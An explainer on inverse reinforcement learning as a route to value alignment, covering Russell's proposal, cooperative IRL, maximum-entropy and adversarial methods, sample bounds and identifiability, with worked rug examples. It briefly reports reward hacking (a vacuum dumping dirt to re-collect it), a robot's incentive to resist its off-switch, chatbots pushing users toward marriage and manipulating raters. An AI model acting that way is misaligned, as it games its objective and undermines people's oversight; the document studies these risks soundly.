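# Learning human values from text, video and other evidence by inverse reinforcement learning

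## The proposal to learn values from the human record

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that start with an agent's behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that scores each step the agent takes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the IRL problem in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. He has since argued that the same idea could help with value alignment, the problem of getting capable machines to act on what people actually care about, and that books, films and other records of human life could supply much of the evidence.

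Researchers proposed learning values from the human record because nobody knows how to write down a complete reward function for them, and short attempts go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dirt it picks up. If it can also empty its container, its best plan is to dump the dirt and pick it up again, forever. Rewarding a clean floor instead fixes this simple case. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) considers a much harder one, a reward function that encodes an entire body of law. Even a literal encoding was far beyond the methods of the time, and it would have served badly because legislators write for readers who apply the text flexibly and already share the background values. A list of prohibitions has similar problems. When Piper asked Russell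 why people could not just write down everything they don't mean, he replied that they have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and multinational companies still find the loopholes (*AI could be a disaster for humanity*, 2019).

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses a comparison with speech to explain why people can't just type in their values. English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule. Russell says people "know" their reward function in the same restricted sense, in that they act as if they had one. This is an assumption, and much of the later argument about IRL is over how far it holds for real people.

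### Russell's case

Russell proposes three principles. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as far as possible, and it has no purpose of its own, not even self-preservation. It starts out uncertain what those values are, and may never become certain. It can learn about them by observing the choices people make. The later version in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. It replaces "values" with "preferences" but is otherwise close to the original.

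Uncertainty about what the owner wants is the robot's main reason to leave its off-switch alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot could clear a cluttered desk, and it puts a 60% chance on the owner wanting this (worth +10) and a 40% chance on the owner hating it (worth −10). Left alone, it should clear the desk, for an expected value of +2, as a robot with a fixed reward of +2 would. If the owner is there to switch the robot off whenever it is about to do the wrong thing, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to +6. So a robot that maximises the owner's reward does better by leaving the switch alone. This depends on the owner pressing the switch at the right moments, and Russell claims proofs only for simple cases, under assumptions that he calls reasonable "if not strictly true".

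A machine that infers the human reward function should not simply adopt it as its own, as Russell's coffee example shows. A robot that watches its owner every morning can infer that coffee is highly desirable, but nobody wants a robot that gets coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, treats this problem as easy to fix. The robot's objective is always to maximise reward *for the human*, and learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is. A robot that learns its owner wants coffee will therefore get coffee for the owner.

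Russell names the same distinction in his lecture *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023). He calls a goal common if everyone who wanted it is content no matter who achieves it, as with painting the wall or slowing climate change. He calls a goal indexical if its value depends on who attains it, as with drinking coffee or ruling the universe. Russell thinks that today's language models, which learn by imitating human text, end up with indexical goals. In *AI* (2024), a talk to safety researchers, he argues that a system trained to imitate goal-driven people will probably acquire something like their goals and pursue them on its own account. His evidence is an anecdote about chatbots that tried to talk users into marriage, plus an appeal to Occam's razor, which falls well short of measuring what goals such models have. He has not softened his view, and according to Mint's *AI pioneer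 Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he now calls training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". He objects to training systems to imitate the text, but still considers it excellent evidence about what people want.

His practical argument for IRL is that plenty of evidence is already available, in "vast amounts of written and filmed information" about what people do and how others react. He expects the technology for building models of human values from this information to arrive long before superintelligent machines do. Companies also have a commercial reason to develop it, he argues, because the whole domestic robot industry would go out of business if one badly designed robot cooked the family cat for its nutritional value without understanding its sentimental value.

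In a shorter statement for the website Edge, Russell emphasizes people's attitudes to what others do. He draws a comparison with customary international law, which requires both that states customarily act in a certain way and that they do so from a sense of obligation. The comparison is a good one, because a record of human behaviour alone contains a great deal of war and theft, and a program that saw only the behaviour might infer that people approve of both. The protests and trials in the same history books would correct that inference.

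The claim about supply is plainly right, and the forecast about technology has partly come true. The AI company Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that to predict text, a language model must represent what the people in the text believe and want. In its example, David must choose between helping his friend Linda with a reference and protecting his own ambitions, and a plausible continuation depends on what both of them want. So models of human wants, learned from the written record, already exist in some form. But language models use them to predict text, and predicting that David will write a lukewarm reference is a different task from working out what would be good for him or Linda.

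Even a very large record leaves gaps. In the 2023 lecture, Russell concedes that nobody has had to make choices in some whole areas, so behaviour gives no evidence about them and people don't know their own preferences there either. He also grants that people are irrational and in conflict with one another, and that some are evil. More film alone will not solve these problems.

### States, rewards and a rug

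To infer a reward function from a recording, a program needs an exact description of what the recording shows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates its description with a small grid of floor squares around a rug, and a simplified version of that grid is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A person stands in a doorway and is going to the kitchen. The rug lies on the direct route.

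- The *state*, s, is the situation at one moment: which square the person is on, and whether the rug is clean.
- An *action*, a, is a step to a neighbouring square.
- A *feature* is a measurable property that might matter to the person, such as being on the rug or having reached the kitchen.
- The *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), gives a number to the step from state s, by action a, to the next state s′. In the simplest models it is a weighted sum of features, so inferring the reward means inferring the weights, usually written θ.
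- A *policy* is a rule that says which action the person takes in each state, possibly with probabilities.
- A *trajectory*, ξ, is one sequence of states and actions, in this case one walk to the kitchen.
- The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. A *discount* factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose reaching the kitchen is worth +10, each step onto the rug is worth −2, and γ is 0.9. The direct route takes three steps, two of them onto the rug, and its return is −2 − 1.8 + 8.1 = 4.3. The way round takes five steps, none onto the rug, and its return is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so this person should walk round.

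Russell's reason for inferring the weights instead of copying the walk is that a reward function is often the most concise description of a task. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192, whereas the value of a mid-game position is a very complicated function of the board. Similarly, if somebody moves the rug, a robot that has the weights can work out a new route, whereas one that copied the old walk may tread on it.

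### Allowing for mistakes

Real people sometimes take the worse route. The usual way to allow for this is to treat them as Boltzmann-rational: they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better options are likelier but mistakes occur. For a choice among trajectories, the formula is

$$P(\xi \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta\, G(\xi'))}$$

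Here C is the *choice set*, the options from which the person is assumed to have chosen, and β is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If the two routes are the only options, the person goes round 50% of the time at β = 0, 56% at β = 0.1, 91% at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 3. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint that the reward function cannot score anything else in the choice set higher.

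A formula like this is an *observation model*, because it gives the probability of a piece of human evidence under any proposed reward function. IRL uses it in reverse, inferring the reward function from the evidence. At β = 1, a person who did not mind the rug would go round it only 18% of the time, since the direct way is quicker. One detour therefore favours "minds the rug" over "doesn't mind" by about five to one.

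Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that assumes least, for a person whose choices are on average within some fixed distance of the best. This justifies the formula reasonably well for random slips, which become rarer as they become more serious, but poorly for habitual biases.

A robot that learns values from human behaviour can do worse if it assumes people are too rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in a simulated navigation task and measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. The loss was smallest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that assumes behaviour is random learns nothing from watching it. If it assumes behaviour is perfect, it cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that predict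 the same best path.

### Doing, reacting and saying

The human record contains at least three kinds of evidence about reward, and the formula needs different inputs for each.

One kind of evidence is what people do. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of somebody doing a task, and its choice set is every trajectory that the person could have produced. Jeon and colleagues warn that the program never observes this set and may get it wrong. Suppose a person walks around a rug on the way to the kitchen. If a stack of boxes blocked the direct route, the detour is not evidence about how the person feels about the rug. People's past actions also leave traces. Somebody must have lined up a row of shoes by the front door, so the state of the room is evidence about the household even when nobody is in it.

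People's reactions are also evidence of their values, as when someone winces at a guest crossing the rug or lunges for a robot's off-switch. Jeon and colleagues treat the off-switch as a choice between pressing it and doing nothing. Each option needs a *grounding*, a mapping to the trajectories it stands for, because the reward function scores trajectories, not button presses. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to follow, and pressing stands for the same path up to that moment, with the robot motionless afterwards. Pressing the switch is then evidence that the person preferred the robot to stop. In films and novels, most reactions are to other people, so it matters that a reaction is evidence about the reward function of the person who reacts. The wince doesn't show how the guest feels about the rug.

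Last, people say what they want, in commands, prohibitions and statements of preference. A sentence has no reward of its own either. Jeon and colleagues map an instruction such as "Do not go over the water" to the set of trajectories that comply with it, and take their average reward. Russell would include numerical ratings here too. He argues that the score a person gives a robot is a possibly noisy report about the reward, not the reward itself. A robot that treats scores this way gains nothing by manipulating the person into raising them, since that only makes the scores less informative. Unlike the other evidence, statements can cover situations that nobody has yet acted in. But they take little effort to make, and people do not always act on what they say.

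### When the person knows that the machine is learning

In the methods described so far, the demonstrator ignores the machine. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, treats the two as players in one game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the weights θ, so the person has, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) puts it, "an incentive to behave informatively". In the original paper's toy example, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person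 made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person would lose 0.02 in the first step and gain about 4 in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested both styles of demonstration in simulated navigation, with 500 random settings of the reward weights, and the instructive style beat the expert one on every measure. The people in that experiment were simulated, however, and the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a real person may find it harder to teach a robot optimally than to do the task well.

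Researchers now tend to call such problems assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method that solves complex ones, though it needs a model that predicts how people will respond to the machine's actions. In his 2024 talk, Russell was pleased with progress on assistants in the video game Minecraft but thought products to replace chatbots were still some way off.

The cooperative version is of limited help with the human record, because hardly anyone in an old film or a novel was acting for the benefit of a learning machine. Instructional videos come closest, since their makers are at least trying to teach somebody. With most of the rest, a program again has to infer people's reward from how they go about their own business.

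## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

Suppose a person can get to the kitchen in two ways. Crossing the rug takes 4 steps, one of them onto a rug tile. Walking round takes 6 steps and touches no rug. Each step costs 1. Under hypothesis A a rug tile costs a further 3, and under hypothesis B it costs nothing. (This rug has simpler numbers than the earlier one. There is no discounting, and the reward for arriving drops out because it is the same on both routes.)

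| | Return from crossing | Return from walking round | Probability of the detour at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | −7 | −6 | 0.73 |
| Hypothesis B | −4 | −6 | 0.12 |

The last column comes from the Boltzmann formula. Under A, for example, it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷) = 0.73. If both hypotheses start with a probability of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86 after one detour. A second detour raises it to 0.97. If the person crosses the rug on the second day instead, A's probability drops to 0.65, so one crossing doesn't fully cancel the evidence from the first detour.

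This was easy because there were only two reward functions and two routes to compare. With twenty features, there are infinitely many settings of the weights, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. The algorithms below are mostly different ways of handling these two problems.

### Assuming that the person is right

The oldest method assumes that the person always acts optimally, so it doesn't model their choices with probabilities. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises every reward function under which the person's behaviour would be optimal. In the basic version, the program is given the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the person's complete policy π. It looks for a reward R(s) for each state.

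Write V(s) for the expected return from state s when the person follows π. If the person takes action a₁ in state s, then a₁ must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action a leads to:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\, V(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

For a fixed policy, V is a linear function of R, so these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, can therefore search all the reward functions that satisfy them.

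The trouble is that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them too, since any behaviour is optimal for somebody who wants nothing. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that makes the person's action beat the next-best action by the largest total margin, less a penalty on large rewards:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[ Q(s,a_1) - \max_{a \neq a_1} Q(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. *Learning from humans*, an explainer in the online magazine The Gradient, points out that the penalty favours simple reward functions. The programmer chooses the penalty's size, λ, and also caps each reward so that the margin can't grow without limit.

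Suppose the person with the rug takes the detour every day, and fix the reward for an ordinary step at −1. The behaviour implies only that a rug tile has a reward of −2 or lower, since the detour is optimal for any such value. The margin term favours the lowest reward allowed, while the penalty favours −2. The program's answer therefore depends heavily on two numbers the programmer made up.

Human inconsistency is a worse problem. If the person takes the detour on 7 days out of 10, both routes are optimal only if the rug penalty is exactly 2, which makes the margin zero. The inferred reward then doesn't reflect the person's clear preference for the detour. Mario Martin notes in lecture slides on the method that an observer also usually has only traces of an expert's behaviour, not the entire policy. Ng and Russell give a version for sampled trajectories, in which the reward is a weighted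 sum of features, and most later methods adopt this set-up.

### Doing as well as the person

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, set a target that is easier to guarantee. They want a policy that earns about as much as the person's policy does, measured by the person's own unknown reward function. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, with weights θ. The expected return of a policy is then θ · μ(π), where

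$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi \Big]$$

is the policy's *feature counts*: how much of each feature it accumulates on average. Two policies with the same feature counts earn the same return whatever the weights are, so the program can reach the target without knowing θ. It works like this:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations to get the person's feature counts. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature counts as well.
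2. Find the weights, with a total size of at most 1, under which the person beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a small number of rounds. It outputs a list of policies, and the robot picks among them at random with suitable probabilities. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) converts such a mixture into one ordinary policy with the same expected return. It also formulates the problem as a single linear program, and solving it was up to a hundred times faster than existing methods in the paper's experiments.

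Suppose again that the person walks round the rug on 7 days out of 10, averaging 5.4 steps and 0.3 rug tiles per trip. A robot that crosses the rug on 30% of its trips has the same averages, so it does as well as the person however large or small the penalty for a rug tile is. If the rug is an heirloom, the robot damages it as often as its owner does. That may be good enough for driving a car in a familiar style, but it isn't enough for learning human values, because the robot still hasn't learned what the rug is worth. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the expert's reward function.

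### Keeping many reward functions in play

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) do on a large scale what the opening calculation did with two hypotheses. Their Bayesian IRL starts from a prior probability for every reward function and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a'))}$$

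D is the set of observed state–action pairs, and Q\*_R(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally under R. Nobody can sum this expression over all reward functions, so the program takes a random walk among them. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current reward function. It always accepts a change that makes the reward function more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. Over a long run, the program spends time near each reward function in proportion to its probability.

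The output is a probability distribution over reward functions. This suits Russell's proposal well, because his off-switch argument needs a machine that represents how uncertain it is. A robot can also use this distribution to choose sensible actions. Before the robot has seen the person move, its expected penalty for a rug tile is 1.5, less than the 2 extra steps of the detour, so on an errand for this person it should cross the rug. After it sees the person take one detour, the expected penalty is 0.86 × 3, or about 2.6, so it should walk round the rug.

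The choice of prior matters because it helps select among reward functions that fit the demonstrations, as the margin and the penalty did in the linear program. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward function under one particular prior, under which most rewards are zero. The older method therefore relied on an unstated prior. Rawat and Rust (2026) recount the proof in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that covers both economics and machine learning.

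A subtler weakness is that the formula treats each action as a separate choice. Suppose three paths with equal reward lead from A to B. At the first fork, one branch is path 3, and the other soon splits into paths 1 and 2. A person who chooses at random at each fork takes path 3 half the time and paths 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. On the way back, the forks come in a different order, so the probabilities change. Because of this effect, called label bias, a program can infer a preference from choices that only reflect the layout of the roads.

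### Maximum entropy

The example of the three paths comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), whose method compares whole trajectories instead. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model's feature counts match the person's. Many distributions over trajectories meet this requirement, and some of them make certain trajectories more likely than others with no basis in the features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, this is again the Boltzmann formula for trajectories, with β = 1, so trajectories with equal reward now get equal probability.

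The remaining job is to find the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. The log-probability of a trajectory is θ · f(ξ) − log Z(θ), where f(ξ) is the feature counts of that one trajectory and Z(θ) is the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. When θ changes, the first term changes at the rate f(ξ), and log Z(θ) changes at the rate of the feature counts that the model expects. The gradient of the average log-probability L is therefore

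$$\nabla_\theta L = \underbrace{\bar{f}}_{\text{observed counts}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid \theta)}[f(\xi)]}_{\text{expected counts}}$$

The program should lower the rug's reward if the person treads on the rug less often than the model predicts, and raise it if the person does so more often. Suppose the person crosses the rug on 3 of 10 trips, an average of 0.3 rug tiles per trip. The rug's reward starts at 0, and the reward for each step is fixed at −1. The model predicts 0.88 tiles per trip, so the gradient is 0.3 − 0.88 = −0.58, and a step of that size lowers the rug's reward to −0.58. The model now predicts 0.81 tiles, so the reward falls further, settling at about −2.85, where the prediction matches the observed 0.3. When actions have predictable results, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best solution. But if the person takes the detour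 on all ten trips, the model's predicted count never reaches zero, and the estimated reward falls without limit unless the programmer adds a penalty or a prior.

With two routes anybody can compute the expected counts by hand. On a road map, the program does it in two passes:

1. Work backwards from the destination. For each state, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the routes from there to the end, reusing the totals of the neighbouring states.
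2. In each state, give each action a probability equal to its share of that state's total.
3. Work forwards from the start with these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.
4. Multiply the visits by the features, subtract the result from the observed counts, adjust the weights and start again.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Their 22 features included miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. They then gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 further trips. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 77.3% for a model that chooses action by action, as in Bayesian IRL. The predicted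 route matched at least 90% of the real one on only 53% of trips, so Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they say the model predicted nearly 80% of paths correctly.

The improvement over the fastest route is modest, and label bias seems to have had little effect on the rival model in practice. The test also measured only how well the models predicted routes. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward function, so nobody could check the learned weights against it. Ziebart and colleagues also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, as though the drivers all had the same preferences. Arora and Doshi (2018) review methods for inferring several reward functions in their survey of IRL.

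When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 version of the model counts the world's randomness together with the person's. Rawat and Rust explain that this leads to a risk-seeking bias, because the model counts luck that the person can't control in a gamble's favor. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a version from 2010, avoids the bias by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices.

Economists had earlier developed essentially the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two are equivalent. But economists explain the noise differently. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person who crosses the rug on 3 days out of 10 is choosing somewhat at random. In the economists' version, she makes the best choice every day, but the observer can't see some of her reasons, such as being late for work. Kang points out that an observer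 can't tell which explanation is right from records of states and actions. Predictions of her route are the same either way, but the explanation matters a great deal when judging whether crossing the rug was a mistake.

### A planning problem inside every guess

To test a proposed reward function, a program has to work out what the person would have done if that were the reward. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the program has to solve it again whenever the proposal changes. Abbeel and Ng's method solves it once per round, Bayesian IRL solves it once per step of its random walk, and the maximum-entropy method solves a softened version at every update of the weights. Ng and Russell's basic program avoids this only because it already has the person's complete policy.

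According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the simplest planning method takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, for |A| actions and |S| states. If six properties describe a room and each has ten possible values, there are a million states. With five actions, one sweep takes about 5 trillion operations. At a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 460 sweeps. The program then changes the weights slightly and repeats the whole calculation. In practice a person can reach only a few neighbouring states in one step, which greatly reduces the number of operations, but each property the designer adds still multiplies the number of states.

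In 1993, economists found a way to avoid some of this computation. Their method first estimates from the data how often people take each action in each state, and treats those frequencies as the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method then has to solve only a few sets of linear equations before it searches for the weights. Because the frequencies are only estimates, they add extra noise. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar order, first fitting the policy and then working back to a reward function that would produce it.

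With enough engineering, IRL works at a large scale. The biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Roads are a favourable case, however, because the map lists every option the traveller had and where each one leads. A novel or a film doesn't provide this information, so a program that learns from it must also work out what would have happened if the characters had acted differently.

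### Neural networks and adversaries

The methods so far depend on a person to choose the features. Guided Cost Learning (2016) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn its own features from the data. It also needs less planning, because the program improves its policy for only a few rounds between changes to the reward. Since the policy isn't yet the best one, the program corrects for this by giving its sampled trajectories different weights.

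Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, also from 2016, turns the search into a contest between two networks. One is a policy π, which acts in a simulator or in the world. The other is a discriminator D, which looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the human demonstrations. Leaving out a bonus for entropy, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

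Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish human steps from the policy's, and then ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce steps that the discriminator classifies as human. Both networks can be trained from samples of behaviour, without the transition probabilities.

If the robot starts by crossing the rug every time and the person usually walks round it, the discriminator soon learns to classify steps onto the rug as probably the robot's. The robot then gets less reward for those steps and crosses less often. Training ends when it crosses as often as the person does. The discriminator can then no longer tell the two apart, so it outputs one half for every step. The policy now copies the person closely, but the reward that trained it no longer contains any information about the rug.

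Even before that point, the discriminator's output depends on the surroundings in which it learned. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged "ant". A GAIL policy failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. Adversarial IRL, or AIRL (2018), did better because its discriminator has two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The part g is meant to represent the reward itself, and h represents how promising each state is in the training environment. After training, the program keeps only g. The damaged ant learned a new crawling gait using the reward from AIRL.

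This is the transfer that Russell hoped for when he preferred learning rewards to copying behaviour, but the proof covers only cases where actions have predictable results and the reward depends only on the state. If the reward also depends on the action, changes in h can make up for changes in g, and separating them requires a further assumption. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues (2026) found a plausible assumption in a study of readers who decide whether to go on to the next chapter of a serial. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so the researchers could set the reward for quitting at zero and measure other rewards against it, but few everyday choices include an option like this.

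### How many demonstrations it takes

Until recently, the bounds on IRL's error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth took a hundred times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) improves this rate to 1/n for a form of maximum-entropy IRL, so ten times as many are enough. The error here is the mismatch between the model's trajectories and the person's, beyond the smallest mismatch that the chosen features allow.

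The *squared* error in the weights themselves falls as 1/n, so halving the error in the estimated rug penalty still takes four times as many trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when actions have predictable results and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate and the squared error grows in proportion to the number of weights. A reward function with a thousand features then needs about a hundred times as many demonstrations as one with ten for the same accuracy.

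The theorem measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour, so a large error can count as small if it barely changes what the person does. If the penalty for a rug tile is 3, the person crosses the rug on 27% of trips, and standard statistics for the two-route example imply that about 20 trips are enough to estimate the penalty to within roughly 0.5. If the penalty is 10, the person crosses about once in 3,000 trips, and the same precision takes about 12,000 trips. A few dozen detours would show that the person dislikes treading on the rug, but not whether the penalty is 6 or 10. On this model, demonstrations are worst at measuring the values that people hold most firmly, because people almost never violate them.

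The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that different weights lead to different behaviour (which is often false, however many demonstrations there are), and that the demonstrations are independent samples from one unchanging policy. The paper contains no experiments. Belomestny and colleagues relax the independence assumption and allow one long record in which each moment depends on the last, as in a real life. But they stress that even a perfectly known policy is compatible with many reward functions, so their method adds a rule for choosing one.

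Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee still holds in a limited sense when the model is wrong. If no setting of the weights reproduces the person's behaviour, the estimate still converges at the fast rate, but to the weights that fit the behaviour best. Suppose the person walks round the rug because the floor under it creaks and a baby is asleep upstairs, and the model has no feature for the baby. More demonstrations will then give a more precise estimate of how much the person cares about the rug, even though the person is trying not to wake the baby.

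## What demonstrations cannot settle, however many there are

A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, but the Boltzmann model lets demonstrations rule it out. Under this model, a person with nothing to gain would take each of two routes half the time, and a month or two of records would show whether she does. But other wrong rewards can't be ruled out, however many more records are collected.

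We can add a third hypothesis, C, to the rug example. Under C, walking on the rug carries no penalty, but the detour passes a window, and the view is worth 3 to the person.

| | Return from crossing | Return from walking round | Probability of the detour at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rug tile costs 3 | −7 | −6 | 0.73 |
| B: a rug tile costs nothing | −4 | −6 | 0.12 |
| C: a rug tile costs nothing, the view is worth 3 | −4 | −3 | 0.73 |

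Every possible record of walks is as probable under A as under C. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, one detour puts A and C at 0.46 each and B at 0.08. After five detours, B is below 1 in 10,000 and A and C are at 0.5 each, and they remain there after five thousand. If a program starts with A three times as likely as C, no number of walks will change that ratio.

This is partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions fit equally well even with unlimited data. In this room, any rug penalty and window reward that add up to 3 fit as well as A and C do. If the maximum-entropy method starts with both weights at zero, it ends with a rug penalty and a window reward of 1.5 each. Every walk includes either the rug or the window, so each update moves the two weights by equal amounts, and the even split comes entirely from the starting point. The fast learning rate that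 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved does not help to tell A from C, because it measures errors only by their effect on behaviour, and mistaking A for C does not change behaviour.

### Potential shaping

A and C are a small case of a general pattern. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward function as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

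This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never alters which behaviour is optimal.

The reason is that the additions cancel. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose a person walks through three states with potentials 0, 10 and 0. The first step gains 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The second step changes by 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is −9 after discounting, because it comes one step later. The total is zero. On a path of n steps all the potentials in the middle cancel like this, and only the two ends remain:

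$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) + \gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path ends in a terminal state, the potential there must be 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks to 0. Either way, the return of every complete path from the same starting state changes by −Φ(s₀), so the person has no reason to choose differently. Shaping also lowers the expected return of every action in state s by Φ(s), which leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged.

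The two reward functions describe a person quite differently, though. Under the shaped one, she gains 9 on entering the middle state and loses 10 on leaving it, while under the original she may not care about that state at all.

Hypothesis C is hypothesis A with a potential of −3 on every square before the rug or the window, and 0 from there on. (The example has no discounting, so γ is 1.) Stepping onto the rug or reaching the window therefore gains 3, which on the rug cancels A's penalty. This works because the person in the example can't turn back. If she could, C would have her pacing forever, since each new pass by the window gains 3 and takes only 2 steps. Potential shaping avoids this by subtracting 3 each time she walks away. So if a real person doesn't pace, that is evidence against C as it stands, but not against a version in which only the first look counts.

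Kang shows that when rewards depend on the state and the action, two reward functions produce the same maximum-entropy behaviour if and only if they differ by a potential. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. If a state has five actions, how often a person takes each one provides four independent comparisons, but there are five rewards to find. That leaves one free number per state, or a million for a room with a million states.

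Making rewards depend on the state alone does not always fix this. Kang shows that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant only if the environment has a suitable layout. A and C both attach their rewards to places, but they still fit the person's behavior equally well because the person makes only one real choice on the walk.

### Sorting reward functions by the data they produce

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out exactly how much each source of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward function. They treat a source as a function whose input is a reward function and whose output is what an observer would see with unlimited time, such as "a detour on 73% of walks". Reward functions with the same output belong to one group. With enough data, a sensible program finds the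 right group but has no evidence for choosing among the reward functions in it.

They describe the use of a reward function in the same way. "Find the best route in this room" is a function g, and it too sorts reward functions into groups, this time by the answer. The evidence is good enough for the job if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In other words, reward functions that produce the same data must also lead to the same answer. A and C pass this test for the room as it is, since the detour is best under both. If somebody boards up the window, A and C fail the test, because the detour is still best under A but the rug is best under C.

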